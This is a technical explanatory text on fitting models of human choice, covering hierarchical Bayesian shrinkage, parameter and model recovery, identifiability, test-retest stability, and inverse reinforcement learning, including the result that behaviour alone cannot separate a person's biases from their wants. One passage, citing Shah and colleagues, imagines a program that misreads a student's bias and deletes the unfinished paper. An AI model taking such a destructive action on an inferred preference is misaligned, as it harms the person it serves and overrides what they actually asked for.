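Few people will answer hundreds of questions about gambles, and an estimate from a few dozen answers can be far off. Hierarchical Bayesian fitting adds information from other people who answered similar questions.

Bayesian fitting begins with a prior, the distribution of how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the person's answers. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of how plausible each value is after seeing them. In a hierarchical model, the prior for one person is the distribution of values across the group, which the program estimates at the same time as the individuals' parameters. Suppose the estimate of a man's α from his own answers is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2, and values in the group average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both distributions are normal,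 each mean is weighted by one over its variance, which is 25 for his answers and 100 for the group. His new estimate is (25 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5) / 125 = 0.58. If 16 times as many answers also gave 0.9, the standard error would fall to about 0.05 and his new estimate would be 0.82.

This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. It makes the estimate more accurate if the 0.9 was mostly noise, and less accurate if the man really is unusual. In *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods*, Balcombe and Fraser (2025) argue that some restriction of this kind is necessary, because prospect theory models quickly become weakly identified or non-identified as their functions become more flexible.

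Scheibehenne and Pachur compared individual and hierarchical fitting on people who made 138 choices between gambles and another 138 a week later. The hierarchical estimates changed less between weeks in absolute terms, but their correlations between weeks were no higher overall. For the rival theory's consistency parameter, the correlation was 0.74 with individual fitting and 0.29 with hierarchical fitting, which had narrowed the estimates to a range of about 0.1 to 0.3. Some people had extreme values in both weeks, so the shrinkage removed real differences between people. The two methods were about equally accurate at predicting each person's second-week choices from their first-week parameters.

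Shrinkage was strongest for the parameters that trade off against each other. Many pairs of values fit one person's answers about equally well, so the group's data strongly influence which pair the program selects. By contrast, *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that a related method made individual estimates significantly more reliable than other common methods did. The benefit evidently depends on the model, the questions and the measure of reliability. When the goal is to learn about one particular person, it is useful to report the estimate with and without the group's data, since a large gap shows that much of the estimate came from other people's answers.

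### Classifying a person by heuristic

Some candidate explanations are rules with no curve to fit, and the analyst can calculate how probable each of these rules is given the answers. Suppose a woman faces the three choices from the previous section, in which the sure sum is $45, $10 or $1, and answers "sure, gamble, gamble". Assume that she has a 10 percent chance of slipping on each question and that the three explanations were equally probable beforehand.

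| Candidate | Predicted answers | Likelihood of her answers | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | sure, gamble, gamble | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 0.89 |
| Curved utility | sure, sure, gamble | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.10 |
| Better worst outcome | sure, sure, sure | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 |

Dividing each likelihood by their total, 0.819, gives the posterior probabilities in the last column. These depend on the assumed error rate. If she makes an error 30 percent of the time, they are 0.62, 0.27 and 0.11.

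The posterior depends even more on the list of candidates. A man who always goes for the largest prize would gamble all three times. Every candidate predicted "sure" for the $45 question, so his gamble there makes each likelihood one ninth of what it was for the woman. Their proportions stay the same, so the posterior for probability weighting is again 0.89. Adding "take the largest prize" to the list would give that rule 0.89 and reduce probability weighting to 0.10.

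The analyst could have noticed the problem without knowing the missing rule. If the man answers each question ten times and always gambles, 10 of his 30 answers must be slips under probability weighting, but we would expect only 3 at an error rate of 10 percent. All 10 are also answers to the same question, whereas independent slips would usually be spread across the three questions.

A missing rule may leave no such sign. Someone who takes any sure sum of at least $40, and otherwise goes for the largest prize, also answers "sure, gamble, gamble". With this rule on the list, it and probability weighting each get a probability of 0.47 given the woman's answers. Repeating the three questions would never separate them, but a choice between $30 for sure and a 5% chance of $100 would. Under the probability weighting in that example, the gamble is worth about $13, so a person who weights probabilities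 that way takes the $30, while a person with the $40 threshold gambles.

Parameter estimates can hide a heuristic in the same way. If δ is very close to zero, prospect theory gives almost no weight to any gain above the worst outcome unless that gain is certain. It then predicts the same choices between gambles with gains as the rule "better worst outcome". An analyst who fits only prospect theory to the choices of someone who follows that rule would report extreme pessimism about probabilities, although the person may never have looked at them.

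### Recovering known parameters and models

Nobody knows a real person's true α, so the analyst can't check an estimate against it. With simulated people there is a true value to compare. Parameter recovery works as follows:

1. Pick parameter values from the range that real people are likely to have.
2. Use the model to simulate answers to the questions that the real person will face.
3. Fit the model to the simulated answers.
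4. Compare the estimates with the values picked in step 1.
5. Repeat with many other values, and check whether errors in one parameter go together with errors in another.

Step 2 matters because the results depend on the questions. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* applies a related analysis to prospect theory and reports that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and that these differences vary with the experimental design. In the extreme case, a person with θ = 0 picks at random, so their answers contain no information about the other parameters.

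Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, used a recovery study to compare hierarchical fitting with maximum likelihood fitting of each person separately. Hierarchical fitting came somewhat closer to the true parameters. However, Scheibehenne and Pachur point out that all the simulated people had the same parameter values. This favours hierarchical fitting, because it pulls each person's estimates towards the group average.

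Nilsson and colleagues also showed that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without λ, the parameter that is supposed to represent it. One way is for α, which sets the curvature, to differ between gains and losses. Suppose λ is 1, so that losses get no extra weight, but α is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses. A gain of $100 is then worth 39.8 and a loss of $100 is worth −63.1, as if losses counted 1.6 times as much as gains. At $10 the ratio falls to 1.3, so only questions with a wide range of stakes could reveal that the cause is α rather than λ. Scheibehenne and Pachur therefore gave gains and losses the same α.

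Even with that restriction, loss aversion can come from sources other than λ. The study's median person, with λ at 1.12, values an even chance of winning €100 or losing €50 at −1.1. Setting λ to 1 only raises this to −0.4, because the weighting function for losses turns a 50% chance into a weight of 71%. This person would still turn the bet down more often than not. A λ close to 1 therefore does not show that someone treats gains and losses alike.

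In model recovery, the analyst simulates sets of answers from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to every set, and counts how often the model that generated the answers wins. If prospect theory wins many of the sets generated by the priority heuristic, then its winning on a real person's answers is weak evidence of how that person chooses. The errors can also mostly favour one model. Expected utility theory is a special case of prospect theory, so prospect theory always fits at least as well, and comparing fit alone would favour it even for people who maximise expected utility. Analysts usually correct for this by penalising flexible models or by scoring held-out choices. *Theory as data compression* (2026) shows that imbalance in the questions can still make recovery asymmetric, because two models with the same number of parameters may differ in how many patterns of answers they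 can produce on those questions.

A recovery study may also find that recovery is only partial. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits models of how far ahead people plan in a pedestrian task and a highway task. For one measure, the correlation between people's true and recovered ranks was only 0.59. That might be enough for comparing groups, but two individuals would often be ranked in the wrong order.

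All these checks assume that the answers come from one of the candidate models. In the planning study, a person who merely becomes more erratic near a vehicle can appear to change how far ahead they plan. In Balcombe and Fraser's least flexible model of prospect theory, the estimated exponent for losses was above 1, which would make people avoid risk when facing losses, contrary to the usual version of the theory. After they allowed utility to behave differently for small payoffs and accounted for the attraction of sure outcomes, the estimate was at or below 1. A recovery study using answers simulated from the simpler model would not have revealed that the estimate depended on these modeling choices.

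### Identifiability and precision

When a parameter is recovered poorly in a recovery study, there may be too few answers, or no number of answers may be enough to determine it. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Precision is how narrowly the available data constrain its value. In the example with 20 answers, both α and θ are identifiable. If the woman gave ten times as many answers in the same proportions, those answers would be about 12 times as likely under the pair with α = 0.5 as under the pair with α = 0.4, and about 6,000 times as likely as under the pair with α = 0.6.

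More answers can't separate two parameters that only ever appear as a product. In a choice between two gambles that involve only losses, λ multiplies the worth of both gambles and θ then multiplies the difference, so a person with λ = 2 and θ = 0.5 makes the same choices as one with λ = 1 and θ = 1. For this reason, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which fitted such models to choices by people and by language models, replaced λ and θ with one consistency parameter for gains and another for losses. Bets that mix gains and losses would help separate λ from θ, since λ then changes how the loss compares with the gain.

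Even when parameters are identifiable, their estimates can remain imprecise in any study of realistic size, as Helzner showed with simulated choosers. The choosers picked among options with three possible outcomes and had to form their own beliefs about the probabilities. The model had a consistency parameter, numbers for the beliefs, and a utility for the middle outcome. Beliefs and utility are hard to separate because the model multiplies them. A 60% chance of an outcome with a utility of 0.5 adds 0.3 to an option's value, as does a 50% chance of an outcome with a utility of 0.6.

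Going from 25 to 50 such choices cut the error in the consistency parameter by 27.1 percent (90% interval: 15.0 to 38.5 percent). This is close to the 29 percent we would expect if error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many choices.

Helzner then replaced half of the 50 choices with gambles whose probabilities were stated. Beliefs play no part in these gambles, so a sufficiently varied set makes the utility of the middle outcome identifiable. Yet the interval around the estimate of that utility narrowed by only 0.8 percent, and the estimate's error did not measurably change. The estimate of the consistency parameter didn't improve either. The gambles were not designed to reveal the middle utility. Better questions, such as a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best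 or worst, might have improved the estimate more.

Whether beliefs could be identified from choices depended on the study's design. These simulations had 10 free numbers describing beliefs, and the choices put 10 independent constraints on them, so the numbers were identifiable, but the estimates were imprecise. A later application to language models had at least 64 such numbers and only 29 constraints, so no amount of data could have determined them all.

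Simulation-based calibration, which tests whether intervals contain the true value as often as they should (for example, 90 percent of the time), does not reveal this weakness. Beliefs and utilities passed when Helzner tested them one at a time, even though the choices had barely distinguished between them. An interval can contain the true value at the right rate and still be too wide to use, so the analyst should also compare its width with that of the prior.

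### Differences between people and their stability

A group average can hide how one person differs from the group. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* analyses the choices of 56 people in a two-armed bandit task, where they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. Each option gave from 1 to 100 points around an average that sometimes jumped without warning. People saw only the reward of the option they chose, so they became less certain about an option the longer they left it unchosen. People tend to choose the better option more often and learn more about it, so a higher expected reward normally comes with lower uncertainty. The experiment included short runs of forced choices to separate expected reward from uncertainty.

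On average, people slightly avoided the more uncertain option. The weight for relative uncertainty was −0.073, with a standard error of 0.028. For 56 people, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, nearly three times the average's size. Individual estimates ranged from negative (avoiding uncertainty) to positive (seeking it). Some of this spread is estimation error, but the average would be a poor guide to any one participant.

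The study also measured two heuristics. The stronger was a tendency to repeat the previous choice whatever its expected reward. The estimate implies that, with all other factors at their averages, people repeat their previous choice about 75 percent of the time. The other was "win-stay-lose-shift", which means staying with an option after an unexpectedly good result and leaving it after a bad one. People relied on win-stay-lose-shift more when they were more uncertain about the rewards. Leaving these heuristics out of the model inflated the estimated effect of uncertainty. For instance, a person who leaves an option after one bad result may switch to the less familiar option without wanting to learn about it.

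Participants came back on another day for a second session in a brain scanner. The correlation between sessions was 0.66 for repetition, 0.62 for the effect of expected reward, 0.46 for win-stay-lose-shift and 0.49 for relative uncertainty. For the effect of total uncertainty, meaning whether people repeat more when both options are uncertain, it was 0.20 and not statistically significant. The researchers regarded the uncertainty effects as stable, but one of the study's public reviewers thought this too liberal, and another called the sample quite small. The second session had half as many blocks and a different pace, which probably lowered the correlations.

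None of these parameters reaches 0.8, the yardstick that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives for retests, which are usually done after one or two weeks. Such low reliability is common in research on risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and finds that those based on choices in tasks are considerably less stable than people's reports of how willing they are to take risks or how often they take them.

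Choice tasks also agree poorly with one another. Frey and colleagues examined this in 2017 with 39 measures of risk-taking. They found a general factor that accounted for 61 percent of the explained variance and seven specific factors, including one for choices between monetary lotteries, according to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* reports that the general factor had a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, higher than that of any behavioural measure. Part of a person's attitude to risk seems to be stable, but a parameter fitted to one set of lottery choices captures only some of that part, mixed with effects specific to lotteries.

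A low retest correlation can come from noisy estimates as well as from real change. The analyst can find out how much of the instability is noise by simulating people whose parameters stay fixed, giving them both sets of questions, and correlating the two sets of estimates. If the correlation is 0.5 for both real and simulated people, the real result is no evidence of change. If it is 0.5 for real people but 0.9 for simulated ones, the real people's parameters probably shifted, or the model describes them badly.

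### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Two parameters do the same job | Their estimates are strongly correlated, and fixing one at a different value hardly worsens the fit once the other adjusts | Fix the utility scale, or add questions on which the parameters have different effects |
| The parameter is not identifiable | Its interval stops narrowing however many answers the simulation adds | Ask a different kind of question, or report only the combination that the answers determine |
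| There are too few answers | Recovered values scatter around the true ones, and the scatter shrinks as answers are added | Collect more answers, expecting to need four times as many to halve the error |
| Consistency has no upper limit | θ keeps rising because every answer agrees with the model | Add questions closer to the person's point of indifference |
| The estimate comes mainly from the group | It moves a long way when the analyst fits the person alone | Report both estimates |
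| The true rule is not on the list | The best candidate needs too many slips, or its slips fall on the same questions | Add candidates, and test them on new questions |
| The questions favour one model | In model recovery, answers from one model often go to another but seldom the reverse | Rebalance the questions |
| The model leaves out a habit | A parameter changes sharply when the model includes repetition or win-stay-lose-shift | Keep the habit in the model |
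| The parameter does not describe a lasting trait | The retest correlation is well below that of simulated people who never change | Limit the claim to the task and the day |

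## Separating a person's biases from what the person wants

A man always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. From this and many similar choices, an analyst estimates that λ, the weight he puts on losses relative to gains, is 2. The analyst can use that number to predict what he will do, but not to tell whether he is making a mistake. Losing $100 may be as bad for him as winning $200 would be good, in which case refusing gets him what he wants. Or he may exaggerate how much a loss will hurt, in which case each refusal costs him $5 on average. Anyone who advises him or chooses for him needs to know which explanation is right.

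An analyst can learn only a person's policy from their choices. That policy results from both what the person wants and their planner, the error-prone process that turns those wants into choices. The problem of separating the two remains even if the analyst knows λ exactly, unlike the trade-offs between parameters inside one model.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and serves the same purpose as the utility function in models of single choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start from behaviour and infer a reward function that could have produced it.

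The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted models of how people and animals learn, and reward functions for building programs that behave well in a given domain. They also argued that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. A driver's goal to "arrive soon and don't crash" still applies in another city, where a list of every turn the driver made at home would be useless.

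Researchers have to assume something about the planner to infer reward from behaviour. They usually assume noisy (Boltzmann) rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and β measures the person's consistency. With two options, this is the choice rule from the first section, with β in place of θ. A person who chooses this way makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the mistakes follow no other pattern.

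Even if the assumption is true, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. Suppose a man values a reward one step away at nine tenths of its face value. If we add 10 to his reward for anything he does at a certain bus stop and subtract 9 from any step that takes him there, he behaves exactly as before, because the later 10 is worth 9 to him when he decides whether to go. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that adjustments of this kind remain possible however rich the data are. The adjustment can matter if the world changes. If the step that used to take him to the bus stop no longer does, the adjusted reward still subtracts 9 for that step but never adds the 10. Observing him in enough different environments can remove this ambiguity, provided that he chooses optimally.

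Systematic errors cause more trouble than random ones. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that the student underestimated the work. A model that assumes noisy rationality can't represent that error, so if it happens every term, the model can fit it only by adjusting the reward, as if the student liked finishing late. The fitting program doesn't flag the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined when the assumed planner is wrong, but it need not be the person's own.

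### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the natural remedy, inferring the planner and the reward together, is impossible from behaviour alone. They assume the observer already has a perfect copy of the person, meaning that the observer knows the person's complete policy and can predict every choice, so further observation would add nothing.

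"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats a planner as a function p that takes in any reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. The paper proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. Since p(R) = π for every R under this planner, the policy rules out no reward function.

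They also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy and give no useful information about the person. The table applies these pairs to the man who refuses the bet, then lists the two sensible accounts from the start of this section. The last column shows what a helper who believed each account would do for him.

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
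| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing: every option has a reward of 0 | He refuses, whatever the rewards are | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Greedy planner | 1 for refusing, 0 for accepting | He takes the option with the highest immediate reward | Refuse |
| Double negation of the greedy account | −1 for refusing, 0 for accepting | He takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | Accept |
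| Exaggerated losses | Money, with gains and losses equally important | He counts losses double by mistake | Accept |
| Painful losses | Money, but a loss is twice as bad as an equal gain is good | He makes no mistake | Refuse |

All five accounts predict the same refusals, even though he never makes a mistake in the greedy account and always makes the worst possible choice in its double negation.

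Offering the man more bets does not help us tell these accounts apart. Suppose he accepts an even chance of winning $300 or losing $100. The two sensible accounts predict this, because the $300 gain is larger than the $100 loss even when the loss is doubled. The degenerate accounts can be changed to fit it too. The greedy account adds a reward of 1 for accepting the second bet, and the other two change in the same way. Degenerate accounts are built from the whole policy, so no choice can contradict them.

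A helper who doesn't know the reward has no safe policy either. Suppose one unit of value depends on whether the man bets. A helper who always refuses for him loses the unit if he wants to bet, one who always accepts loses it if he doesn't, and one who tosses a coin loses half a unit on average in both cases. In the general version by Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann draw on, every reward function is possible, and for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

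### Why a preference for simple accounts does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the degenerate accounts, even though those accounts look contrived. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

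Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is 10,000 bits long, and that applying a planner to a reward function takes another 100 bits. Any compatible pair must then be at least 9,900 bits long, because a shorter pair plus those 100 bits would be a program for the policy of under 10,000 bits. The indifferent account adds to the policy a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward. If these additions take 100 bits, the account is 10,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. The greedy account and its double negation need only slightly different additions.

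Preferring simpler accounts also doesn't reliably separate a sensible account from its opposite. For any pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and use a new planner that reverses the signs again before doing what p does. The new pair produces the same policy, and its program is only two short instructions longer, but it attributes to the person the exact opposite of what they want.

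The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument requires a "reasonable" one. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if a few basic operations are short to write in it, such as applying a planner to a reward, picking the largest of several numbers, or reversing a sign. Ordinary languages meet this condition. Someone who already knew the true account of the man could design a language in which that account has the code "0" and every other account is very long, which would make the true account the simplest.

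The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments. A full account of someone's biases must include how strong each one is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when a psychologist argues the other side. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate accounts. Even if it is false, the sensible account is only as simple as they are, so simplicity gives no reason to choose it.

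The paper considers counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this does not solve the problem. It also considers requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent account in half of all situations and the greedy account in the rest.

These results concern a search through every possible planner. In practice, researchers choose a limited family of planners and find the best fit within it. The theorem implies that any separation of biases from wants they obtain this way comes partly from the family they chose, and that a good fit is not enough to justify the separation.

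### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about the reward or the planner a "normative assumption" if observation alone cannot supply it. People often agree about what someone wants and which of that person's choices are mistakes. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share normative assumptions. Rambachan also made one in his test for mistakes by judges, when he restricted which of a defendant's characteristics could affect how a judge weighs the two kinds of error.

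Suppose the man has $1,000 and refuses the bet when someone describes it as winning $110 or losing $100. Later he accepts an even chance of ending up with $1,110 or $900, which is the same bet. If only the final amount matters to him, at least one of his answers is a mistake. Without that normative assumption, he may simply want to avoid anything that someone calls a loss. Even with it, the two answers don't show which one was the mistake.

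Evidence about how a person reached a decision can help separate their biases from what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls a bet that Bob has made with great confidence. She may want to win money and think, from her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the one hand that beats hers. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she computed the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would also have to know which part of the procedure represented her chance of winning. A record of where she looked is easier to get, but looking is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies.

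An analyst who makes a normative assumption can at least state it, replace it with a plausible alternative and see whether the conclusion changes. For the man with the bet, the advice reverses if we treat the double weight he gives to losses as something he wants instead of an error, so the advice comes from the assumption and not from his choices.

### Naming the biases in advance

One approach is to list the biases a person might have, give each a parameter, and estimate those parameters together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) took this approach. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the paper used Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and showed that repeated errors distort the results of methods that assume noisy rationality.

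Hyperbolic discounting means that value falls steeply over the first days of a delay and more slowly afterwards. A common formula makes an amount x after D days worth x / (1 + kD). If k is 0.2, then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved 30 days into the future, they are worth 14.3 and 15.3, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. One parameter explains both choices. In a model with noisy rationality and a constant discount rate, one of them has to be a slip, and if the person takes the immediate $100 every time, the fitted model will imply that the person hardly cares about the extra $10.

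The formula alone doesn't determine which choice serves the person better. Putting k in the planner settles that by assumption, but an equally accurate model could instead put a preference for immediate payments in the reward. The approach also assumes that the list of biases includes the right one. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that wrongly attributes the late student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting. It might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

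A user can test part of this. Someone who overvalues the present and knows it should sometimes pay to remove a temptation, for instance by locking money away, while someone who truly prefers the earlier payment has no reason to. If the student instead underestimates the workload, the student's own forecasts should be too short even when nothing tempting is available. Tests like these can show that a named bias is the wrong one, but they support a division into bias and want only if we also assume that people's advance plans express what they want better than their choices in the moment do.

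### Learning the planner from data

Since nobody has a full list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They did so in simulation, where they knew the true reward. Their twelve demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward, and each move had a chance of sending them sideways instead. One demonstrator planned optimally, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these.

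The learned planner was a neural network that took in a grid and its rewards and returned a policy. The researchers could hold the rewards fixed and train the network to match the demonstrator's moves, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its moves matched. The theorem rules out learning both at once without further assumptions, so they added some. Both versions assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar grids. One version also used 7,000 grids with known rewards to train the planner, then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. The other had 8,000 grids with unknown rewards and assumed that people are close to optimal. It started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

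The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. They also tested how often the fitted model predicted the demonstrator's moves after the grid's walls changed.

| How the program got its planner | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
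|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Its reward score was 2.6 percent for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which demonstrator it observed. A user who chose the method that best predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves would have picked the one that learned least about what that demonstrator wanted.

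Both methods with extra assumptions did better on average than assuming a fixed planner, but using a neural network as a planner hurt performance. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation for an optimal planner, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 percent. The exact planner also scored at least 87.5 percent for the biased demonstrators without noise, but only 8.7 percent for two of the noisy ones. On these grids, ignoring a mild bias often did less harm than ignoring noise, perhaps because a biased demonstrator usually still ends up near the best square. The researchers concluded that programs would need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

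Using the method on a real person requires tasks in which the person's reward is known. Paying players for points in a game nearly meets this requirement, although some will also want to finish quickly or impress the experimenter. A user of the method could test for such motives by raising the payment, which should change the players' choices if they care about anything besides payment. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way everywhere, which is harder to defend because people have rules of thumb for particular domains. Training the planner on one kind of task with known rewards and testing it on another kind would show how well it generalizes.

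### Errors that reveal what a person wants

Biases can sometimes help us learn what a person wants. If a woman is perfectly consistent, her choice of $40 over a gamble shows that she values the $40 more, but not how much more. If her choices are noisy and we know that θ is 1, we can infer from her taking the $40 in 79 percent of her choices that the difference in value is about 1.3.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this effect in simulation in *Human irrationality*. They changed how an optimal planner evaluates its options to produce noise, optimism, short-sightedness and other departures from rationality. A program that was given the exact departure then inferred the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour. In small random decision problems, every type of departure except one modelled on prospect theory had some setting at which the behaviour revealed more about the reward than rational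 behaviour did.

In one example, a program tries to infer a driver's reward function from how she merges into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A short-sighted driver swings out to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, and otherwise merges between the cars. With four possible reward functions, the program learned almost nothing about which was the true one from watching drivers who planned 7 steps ahead. It learned more from drivers who planned 3 steps ahead, about as much as it would from narrowing four equally likely candidates down to two.

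This benefit depends on having the right model. When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one, and the program then infers that the larger one is not worth much more. In many cases, though, knowing the type of bias without its strength was enough, and even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness gave better results than assuming noisy rationality.

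All these people were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, real people show a mixture of biases and nobody can look up their true rewards to check the answer. To apply the finding, a user therefore has to establish the type of bias separately, for example from choices in which the reward is not in doubt.

Uncertain situations can be informative in a similar way. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 percent. At exactly 20 percent, treating and not treating are equally good only if she considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. Her decisions about clearly ill or clearly healthy patients would reveal little about that ratio, since almost any doctor would make the same ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that such trade-offs are easier to identify when the decisions are more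 uncertain, and extends the result to some suboptimal decision makers. The paper avoids the theorem by assuming that the person's preferences consist only of a trade-off between types of mistake. A user can look for evidence against that assumption, such as a doctor whose threshold depends on whether the patient is insured.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, the paper constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person has a peculiar bias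 that affects only actions extremely close to the observed ones.

They also give a condition that excludes such cases, called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of each action to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters vary. They measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's actual choice probabilities, which is 0 when the two agree. If someone refuses a bet 90 percent of the time and the model predicts 80 percent, the divergence is 0.037. Under the condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence. If c is 2 and the average divergence is 0.037, the expected squared error is at most 0.037, so the typical error is no more than about 0.19.

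The reasoning is simplest with plenty of data. A small divergence then means the true reward explains the choices almost as well, under the assumed model, as the best-fitting reward does. Log-concavity means the fit worsens quickly away from the best-fitting reward, so the true reward must be close to the best-fitting one. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

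The condition usually fails if an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that this can happen on a grid of only nine squares, where moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A user can check for such reversals by simulating the assumed model over the whole range of rewards.

Most of the experiments used simulated biases, but one used human data. Ten people played a game where they tried to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and tried to infer the pad's location from its behaviour. As they moved their assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred location shrank. The result is encouraging,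 but the pooled policy may not describe any one of the ten players, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the behaviour it was supposed to match.

The bound doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it rests on the assumption that the true planner would identify a unique reward. The divergence also compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, so a user can measure it only in tasks where that reward is known. In the spacecraft game, the reward was known because the researchers had placed the pad themselves.

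### Inferring what drivers overlook

Some recent work reverses the problem by assuming the reward and inferring the bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who cannot attend to everything on the road. The driver first picks a subset of the objects in view, then plans as if nothing else were there. The driver is more likely to pick subsets that lead to better driving, but each extra object carries a penalty of 1. A bias λ makes the driver more or less likely to include a particular kind of object.

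Suppose noticing a patch of ice would raise a driver's expected reward by 12, and she has a λ of −10 for ice. Noticing it then has a net value of 12 − 1 − 10 = 1, and by the usual choice rule she notices it about 73 percent of the time. With a λ of 0 she would almost always notice it, so her driving reveals the bias. If overlooking a parked car would lower her expected reward by 100, she would almost always notice the car even with a λ of −50, and her driving would look the same as if she had no bias. When the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a simple grid, they likewise recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less accurately.

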